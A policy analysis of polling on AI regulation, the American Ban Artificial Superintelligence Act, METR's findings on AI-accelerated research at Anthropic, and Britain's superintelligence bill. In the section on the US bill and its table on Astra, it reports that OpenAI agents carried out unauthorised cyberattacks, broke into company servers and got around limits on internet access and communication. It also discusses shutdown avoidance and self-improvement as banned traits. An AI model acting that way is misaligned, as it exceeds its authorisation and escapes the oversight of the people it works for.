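Many people tend to agree with any statement in a poll, particularly on subjects they have rarely thought about. The AI Policy Institute's 82 per cent comes from an agree-or-disagree item with no opposing argument. The statement just before it presented "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI as a fact and called for Congress to deal with it. The 82 per cent item amounts to a conditional ban on smarter-than-human AI, much like the two answers that together drew 64 per cent in Bryson Gillette's survey.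 That survey also offered permissive answers. Agreement bias probably explains some of the 18-point gap, though the surveys were also eight months apart and used different samples.

Offering a middle option also lowers the figures. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found 72 per cent in favour of slowing AI development and 8 per cent in favour of speeding it up. That year the AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, let people answer that the pace was fine, and 30 per cent did. Only 49 per cent called development too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC also offered a middle answer in the autumn of 2026. In their poll, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Because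 this question and the AIMS one have similar formats, the 15-point rise in "too fast" answers since 2023 is decent evidence that worry has grown.

The definition of the technology affects support most when the proposed ban is permanent. Only 17 per cent of Bryson Gillette's respondents said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, against 30 per cent for superhuman AI. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence is much nearer to the pollster's expert-level AI than to its superhuman AI. When a poll doesn't define superintelligence, many respondents will imagine a machine far beyond human ability. The 2023 question is an example of the confusion, since PC Gamer took it to be about AGI and 21 per cent of respondents didn't know what to answer.

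Competition with China has a less clear effect on opinion. CBS News and YouGov found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, and CBS News gives this as one reason why so few want to stop development completely. In Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought that the country should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people which mattered more, 73 per cent chose developing AI "safely and responsibly" and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

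The Reuters wording favours caution, because few people oppose responsibility. Still, earlier polls found the same preference. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute put the China argument to voters in five different ways, and the majority rejected it each time. TIME reported in 2024 that three-quarters of voters in both parties preferred a careful approach over a race. A clean test would ask both halves of a sample about the same ban but mention China to only one half.

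Mentioning a drawback does not seem to reduce support for rules in general. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. A ban would give up whatever benefits a stronger system might have brought. Among Bryson Gillette's respondents, 67 per cent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

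Sponsors influence results mainly through their choice of question. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, published a figure that combines two restrictive answers. The AI Policy Institute leads its report with the popularity of mandatory standards, and the low figures for a ban and for no regulation fit that message equally well. News organisations have less at stake, and their results on pausing or slowing AI, 48 per cent for Politico and 55 per cent for Reuters, are lower than most of the advocates' figures. But they also asked different questions, so sponsorship may not explain the whole difference.

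The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, which has no cause to promote, also found plenty of demand for regulation. In its June and July 2026 polling, 68 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 per cent thought it had done about the right amount, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. The share saying too little had risen from 65 per cent in February and March, and from 53 to 58 per cent among Republicans.

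### What the exit polls asked

In the November 2026 midterm elections, NBC News asked voters how much AI and data centres had mattered to their vote for the House of Representatives. Twenty-three per cent called the issue crucial and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. But it came last of the five issues listed, well behind government corruption at 90 per cent and the cost of living at 89 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

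Broadband Breakfast describes the issue as AI and data centres together, but Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres, and adds that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new one in their community. Neither report includes a question about superintelligence, a pause, a ban or a licence. Voters could have called the issue crucial because they were angry about electricity bills or because they feared extinction.

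CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a separate exit poll that also focused on data centres. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and big majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area. This is useful evidence about data centres and the general mood, but voters can oppose a data centre because of its noise and water use without having a view on the AI it runs.

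Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, conclude from the NBC result that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That conclusion is reasonable, but the mandate isn't for any particular law in the new Congress. Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against the Republicans.

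Voters also worry more about nearer dangers than about superintelligence. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to the hacking of secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk that many jobs would be lost. Only 33 per cent, though still a large share, saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

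How much an issue matters to voters can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion published by the magazine that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. They noted that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. So far, opinion has moved slowly. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of Americans who think AI is bad for society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September 2026, in a month of exceptionally alarming news.

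### How much support a ban has

Data for Progress found the highest support for an actual bill, at 68 per cent overall and 63 per cent among Republicans. The overall figure is close to the 63 per cent the AI Policy Institute found when respondents chose between a ban and no regulation, probably because Data for Progress also offered no other policy to those who opposed the bill. Its question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only the pause had to support or oppose both.

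A ban is the first choice of a much smaller group. Twenty-one per cent preferred one to strict guardrails, and 30 per cent said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. The true share of Americans whose first choice is a ban on superintelligence is probably roughly between a fifth and a third. About half favour a pause on stronger AI when the pollster also presents the case for continuing. Around two-thirds back a prohibition if the only alternative is to leave the companies alone.

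Majority support for a ban should hold as long as Congress offers voters no alternative, but much of it could move to a rival bill with binding safety standards. Republicans and Democrats would be about equally likely to switch.

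## What would the American bill to ban superintelligence do?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and outlaw any system with any of six listed traits. It would also halt work on the largest models and create a federal department to license that work afterwards. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, was among the original House sponsors. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

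Of these measures, the list of traits would probably have the most immediate effect, because some AI systems already have them.

### A narrower definition of superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it three weeks later. Their summary of 3 September defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The press release of 23 September, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Standard describes the definition in the House bill in nearly the same words.

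Suppose a regulator divides human thinking into 20 domains. A system that equals skilled people in all 20 and beats them in eight would be superintelligence under the first definition but not under the second. Such a system is AGI in the ordinary sense, so the change exempts AGI from the permanent ban unless it surpasses people in most domains. A system that beats people in 11 domains and is very poor at the other nine would still be superintelligence under the second definition, even if one of the nine was planning a long project.

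The result depends heavily on how the regulator lists the domains. Splitting mathematics into five domains would bring a system that is good at mathematics much closer to "most". The sponsors' wording also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. An average adult knows little law or chemistry, so a strong chatbot might already exceed one in most fields that involve only reading and writing. It would do far worse against the best specialist in each field.

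Both versions have a second test, based on danger instead of skill. In the first version, a system counted as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The release of 23 September mentions only overthrowing it, and adds the destruction of humanity. Dropping "undermining" matters because a system could undermine a government with a good disinformation campaign without coming close to overthrowing it.

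The September summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The release's definition omits such systems, so the ban on precursors would have to stop a company from keeping a system that needed only a little more training to become superintelligent.

### The six precursors

Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be unlawful. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, names four of the six: avoiding shutdown without human help, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons,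 and recursive self-improvement. The last is probably HK01's shorthand for the trait that Reason quotes.

The drafters seem to have combined two laws in their list of traits, one against the route to superintelligence and another against present dangers. A system that automates AI research could plausibly lead to superintelligence, since it could help design its successor. Being able to design a pathogen makes a system dangerous whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence, but doesn't bring superintelligence any closer. The phrase "could lead to" is also very broad. If a court treated the six traits as examples instead of a complete list, a better memory or a longer attention span might qualify too.

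The bill would make it unlawful to develop, possess, fund or deploy superintelligence or any system with one of these traits. The summary of 3 September mentioned only development and deployment. The ban on possession would cover a company that finished training such a system before the law took effect and only kept it on its servers. The ban on funding would cover investors. Deployment includes internal use, so the ban would also cover unreleased research models like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

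### The pause and the new department

The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but the American bill would make developers above it stop. A new secretary for AI would adjust the threshold every year. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable systems.

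The pause would forbid developers to train, modify or fine-tune any system above the threshold. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that adapts a finished model to a task or corrects its behaviour. Developers also could not deploy systems they had not yet released. The pause would not remove models already on the market, but developers could not change them. Read literally, the rule would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, which can't be what the sponsors want.

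The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. HK01 reports that the president would appoint the secretary, with a board of experts as advisers. A president who disliked the law would therefore have to staff the department before companies could resume work. Opponents of AI in Congress would be tempted to withhold the department's funding to prolong the pause.

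After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing system. Companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and the department would have to approve each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect models before release, and could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions would face up to 20 years in prison.

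According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the "destruction" of a superintelligence but the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, from a model with precursor traits. A developer could apparently keep such a model if it removed the traits. Some traits would be very hard to remove, because the skills that make a model a good programmer also help it find security holes and write the code for AI experiments.

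### Would Astra be legal?

OpenAI's Astra, on sale since September, is a good test case because OpenAI's president suggested that it might already be AGI. The table applies the bill's two definitions and the four traits that HK01 names to Astra.

| Test | Evidence | Likely result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (3 September definition) | Brockman's suggestion that Astra could qualify as AGI | Unlawful, if he is right |
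| Exceeds humans across most domains (later definition) | AGI only has to match humans, so his remark doesn't settle it | Probably lawful if the comparison is with specialists, doubtful if it is with the average adult |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | The July agents broke into a company's servers, which is a very long way from this | Lawful |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | OpenAI has an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction | Unlawful if automating single tasks is enough |
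| Carries out unauthorised cyberattacks | OpenAI's agents did so in July, mostly with a different, internal model | Probably unlawful |
| Avoids shutdown without human help | The same agents got around limits on internet access and communication, which is not the same as resisting shutdown | Unclear without a direct test |
| Improves weapon design | The sponsors point to AI-designed viruses, but do not connect them with Astra | Unclear without a direct test |

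CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the research intern in September. The cyberattack row relies on the inference that a flagship model released in September can do roughly what an internal model did in July. OpenAI could reply that it trains its products to refuse such requests. But the first trait on the list is a "capacity", and if the drafters meant the others the same way, a model that can break into a server would still fail even if it usually declines to.

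Astra almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train. Under the pause alone, OpenAI could keep selling it unchanged. But if Astra has even one precursor trait, the ban on precursors would make it illegal for OpenAI to sell it or keep a copy. The ban would therefore largely cancel the protection that the pause gives to released models.

### The objection that the bill bans today's AI

Del Schlangen made this case in Reason on 19 November 2026 by quoting the bill's sponsors. The sponsors claim in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen allows that people could argue about whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but he points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. He also objects that the bill would punish developers for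 what a system could do, even if it had caused no harm, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The recklessness standard makes the first point more serious, because an executive who carried on after the sponsors had announced that such models have the forbidden abilities would find it hard to plead ignorance.

The sponsors would most likely answer that they do mean the bill to cover existing systems. In their release, they list what today's models can do and then call the companies' continued race "unacceptable". Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, which implies that some systems already have them.

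Casar also described the first trait more narrowly, as the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". On that reading, automating the process means taking over all of it, and an AI research intern working under human direction would be legal. American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so the narrower reading might well prevail, though it would not exempt a model that can hack.

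Banning something for what it could do is less strange than Schlangen suggests. Possessing a nerve agent is a crime even if no one releases it. The comparison is imperfect because a nerve agent has almost no peaceful use, whereas a model that can find a security flaw in a company's network can also help the company fix it.

Schlangen is right that the bill's text would outlaw at least some systems that companies now use, which is hard to tell from the title or the sponsors' summary. Developers also can't tell from the bill how much hacking ability is too much. The drafters could fix much of this by setting a measurable level for each trait, such as a score on a standard test of cyberattacks, and by giving companies time to bring existing models below those levels.

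### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence on whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

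A faster pace could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level. The bill leaves a court to decide whether a 70 per cent speed-up is a "great" one.

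The estimate is also less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks involve tasks with clear answers, which AI handles best. Employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying that on average it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help. Even if it is accurate, progress could still have only doubled, because researchers who write code 12 times as fast have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

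Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a road map" for speeding up too. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgment. AI companies don't pay METR for its work, though they do give it access to their models.

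A threshold that Anthropic set for itself could help a court interpret "greatly". Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is the plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and was giving her own opinion. Her conclusion is plausible but not certain, because METR's central estimate is just under the twofold threshold and its range extends well to either side.

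In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the time. A regulator that relied on company reports would also have underestimated the acceleration.

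Most of the speed-up comes from models that Anthropic has not released. These models are more likely than any product, including Astra, to meet the bill's first test, and the relevant terms for them are "possess" and "deploy internally".

### Casar's "skinny bill"

The day after METR's report came out, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with RSI until people had better control of the situation. He called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

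The Act is not much help as a model for a skinny bill, which would depend entirely on its definition of recursive self-improvement. Casar said in September that the Act targeted recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but Schlangen found that the term appears only once in the text, without a definition.

AI companies don't agree on what counts as self-improvement. CityNews reports that some use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, and others only for AI that improves a model entirely by itself. Under the first definition, the industry has been doing it for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people already use one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban on that would forbid ordinary programming tools in AI laboratories.

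The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention. A ban limited to full automation would be clear, but it would not cover anything that METR measured, because people still direct the research at Anthropic. A company could also easily evade the ban by keeping one employee to approve each step, since the work would then no longer be fully automatic.

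A workable law would have to draw its line somewhere in between. It could limit the speed-up, as Anthropic's threshold does, though METR's wide range shows how hard that is to measure even with unusual access. It could instead limit particular practices, such as letting an AI system start a training run without a person's approval. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a delay under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An inspector can check a waiting period much more easily than a rate of progress. But the delay would only slow the process of models developing their successors, not stop it. Casar responded the same evening that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it.

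Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, had planned a similar ban before Casar suggested his. Stan (2026) reported on 29 September, in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would forbid self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as a temporary part of a broader package of regulation. Khanna's and Casar's bans are both conditional, unlike the permanent ban in the Sanders bill, so cautious members of Congress may find them easier to vote for.

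### The bills after the midterms

The Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version is still in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and could rewrite the precursor list at the same time.

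Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Ansari said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1". The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Ansari sits on two subcommittees of the House oversight committee but has no leadership post there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Sanders and Casar said in September that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won, but the party as a whole has not promised to make it one.

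To pass the House, the bill needs a majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate it needs 51 votes, because the Republican vice-president would break a tie against it. But opponents in the Senate can prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to stop them. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, although both parties have so far kept it for ordinary legislation.

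The president can then veto the bill, and Trump very probably would, since he told the United Nations in September that he would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. If Democrats held bare majorities and all voted for the bill, they would still need 72 Republicans in the House and 16 in the Senate.

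Any ban before Trump's term ends in January 2029 therefore needs the Republican support that Casar hopes for. A skinny bill faces the same thresholds as the full one, but its supporters could attach it to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which a president is much more reluctant to veto. The full bill, which would create a new cabinet department, is too long to attach in this way.

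## What would the British bill do, and have other countries followed?

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Bill would permanently ban superintelligence, restrict the resources and capabilities that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Unlike the American bill, it has no pause on large models and no licensing scheme. Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

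MPs can introduce a bill of this kind with only a title and a summary, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Parliament's work. The best guide to the contents is therefore ControlAI's full draft from May 2026, which the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. After Sobel introduced the bill, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted a definition that matches the draft almost word for word, but other clauses may have changed.

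### A definition based on national security

ControlAI defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition depends on what a system could do, so a superintelligence that obeyed every order would still be illegal. The draft has no conditions for lifting the ban, so a superintelligence would remain illegal even if there were a scientific consensus that it was safe.

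An earlier amendment of Sobel's, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, used a narrower definition than the bill. It covered only systems able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system that could paralyse the British police without causing trouble abroad would probably meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

In his speech to the Commons, Sobel described superintelligence as an entity that could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, but the bill's definition includes none of these abilities. If the government found a system copying itself across the internet, it would still have to show that the system could defeat one of the four authorities and do serious damage as a result.

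The more usual approach is to compare AI with people. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the best definition came from a Google DeepMind paper with five levels of ability (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). AI at level 1 is about equal to an unskilled person, while AI at level 5 outperforms everyone. The American bill also compares AI with people, in addition to its separate test of danger.

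The two approaches disagree about some fairly plausible systems.

| System | Superintelligent by comparison with humans? | Superintelligent under ControlAI's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoes every specialist in science, law and medicine, but can only answer questions | Yes | Doubtful, because a person would have to act on the answers |
| Can shut down police and army networks, but can do nothing else | No | Probably |
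| Beats humans at everything and obeys every order | Yes | Yes, if it could defeat the authorities when ordered to |
| Many agents, each as good as a competent programmer, that could cripple the intelligence services together | No, if the regulator judges each agent separately | Yes, if a court treats them as one system |

The cyberweapon in the second row is the best argument for ControlAI's approach, since a test based on comparison with humans would not cover it. But the ban also applies to the government, so it could stop Britain's own armed forces from building such a weapon, which ministers would be unlikely to accept.

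A regulator can test for human-level performance well before a system reaches the limit. It can give each new model the same exams that lawyers and chemists take and track the scores as they rise. But as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, someone still has to decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable.

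Nobody can run the equivalent test for the British definition, because it would mean letting the system act against the police. The regulator would have to rely on simulations, and whether a system was banned would depend on the country's defences at the time. If the intelligence services improved theirs, a banned system could become legal without changing. A developer could not work out alone whether its system was banned, since the state keeps its weaknesses secret. ControlAI's draft would let government inspectors test a system in private and keep their methods and detailed results from the company.

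The threshold might also be lower than ControlAI intends. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that AI tools had "enabled" a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The government had to take some services offline, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A prosecutor could argue that tools able to stop a government department from doing part of its job meet the definition. An interruption to benefits probably does not count as serious damage to national security, but the draft sets no minimum for how much of the government a system must be able to disrupt, or for how long.

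### The rules on precursors

A regulator probably could not apply the definition with confidence until very late, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from its rules on precursors.

The rules on compute are the mildest. The Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers, such as data-centre operators. These suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much computing each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft contains no compute threshold, so exceeding the American bill's 10^25 operations would not in itself be an offence.

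ControlAI also lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI system can use it with no more than token human involvement. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering their training data, to avoid any meaningful improvement in these skills. Anyone who set out to improve one could face the same charge as someone building a superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

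Models that already have these skills would stay legal to own, sell and use. OpenAI could keep selling Astra in Britain even if it can hack, but a British laboratory could not set out to train a model meaningfully better at hacking. Schlangen's objection that the American bill bans today's AI therefore applies much less to the British one. The main exception is an emergency power for the Home Secretary to order a company to restrict a system, for up to six months at a time, if one of these skills was approaching a dangerous level. The Home Secretary could use this power even if the company had broken no rule.

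The draft measures improvement against the system's own earlier abilities, not against the best system on the market. On a literal reading, a start-up could break the law by giving its own model skills that Astra already has. Financial firms in the City of London might also have trouble, because acquiring money is one of the precursor skills. A firm that improves a trading system until it can earn enough, unsupervised, to rent its own servers is arguably improving that skill. Its lawyers would answer that a skill counts only if improvement in it suggests that superintelligence is near, which is hard to believe of a program that only trades shares.

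General-purpose models are a harder case because their programming and hacking skills overlap. If a developer's work had meaningfully improved one of the four skills, the court would presume a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have stopped, but ignoring the required precautions could be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. These presumptions reduce how much a defendant benefits from doubt under a ban, and would probably make it very risky to train a leading general-purpose model in Britain.

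Automated AI research would be illegal outright, again with a maximum sentence of life. The ban would apply when an AI system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Casar's "skinny bill" would need a similar test, which an inspector could apply using a company's records. For the four skills, ControlAI disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on research has no such rule, so perfunctory approval might be enough to avoid the ban.

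The draft also needed proofreading. Its fine for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

The offences would apply only where a substantial part of the activity takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be the most exposed of the leading companies. Under the draft, technical and organisational steps count as well as computing, so the company's London staff could break the law by designing a system that was then trained on computers abroad.

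### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

The Home Secretary would have to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence, restricts precursors and provides for inspections. The draft requires at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year and an annual report to Parliament. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives.

This is only a duty to try, so a government that held the meetings but reached no agreement would have complied. It would at least have to report regularly to Parliament on what it had attempted. The choice of minister is odd, since the Foreign Office normally handles treaties.

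### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI spent months recruiting parliamentarians before it had a bill to offer them. By December 2025, more than 100 had joined its call for stricter regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, led the effort. The article also lists the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. That month, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel reminded his party of its election promise to regulate the most advanced AI and proposed a law that would make it illegal to pursue superintelligence.

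The campaign then moved to the House of Lords. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI for its support as he opened the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In a Lords speech archived by Westminster Brief, another peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Fortune (2026) reported that by July more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign and that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading it.

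Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, as well as former civil service head Robin Butler, former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and Labour's John McDonnell.

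The letter has 70 signatories, little more than half the number of coalition members. Members of the coalition had agreed that superintelligence was a security threat and that the most powerful AI needed binding rules, but they had not agreed to a ban. Some may not have had time to sign the letter, but the gap suggests that ControlAI has less support for prohibition than for regulation. Even if every signatory were an MP, they would make up only about 11 per cent of the 650 in the Commons.

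### The government's answer

The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach, but left open the possibility of narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Ministers had been noncommittal for months. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, said in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that its possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

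Disagreement over the definition is a reason to draft carefully, but it doesn't explain why the government preferred no statute at all. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

Burnham sounded much more worried on 30 November. He told a committee of MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that the world was at a tipping point. The next day, 10 Downing Street's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and gave his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants other countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents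 quickly, independent experts must check their work, and AI must serve the public good.

Taken literally, Burnham's principle would rule out many of the systems that Sobel wants to ban, because a machine that could override the government on its own initiative would not be under human control. But Burnham plans to keep AI under human control through standards and independent checks, and he did not propose a ban. He did promise to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, half of what the letter had requested. The campaigners can't claim much credit, since Burnham based his warning on advice from the AI Security Institute and recent conversations with the heads of AI companies.

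### Why the bill will probably not pass

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP proposed it, not the government. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills usually have little chance of passing without government support, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel wrote in July that his would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

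The bill's main obstacle is the shortage of debating time. The Commons reserves 13 Fridays, or 65 hours, in each session for private members' bills, according to the Hansard Society's *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?* (2022). MPs who win a ballot get priority for those hours. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which let him make a short speech on a busy Tuesday but gave his bill no priority afterwards.

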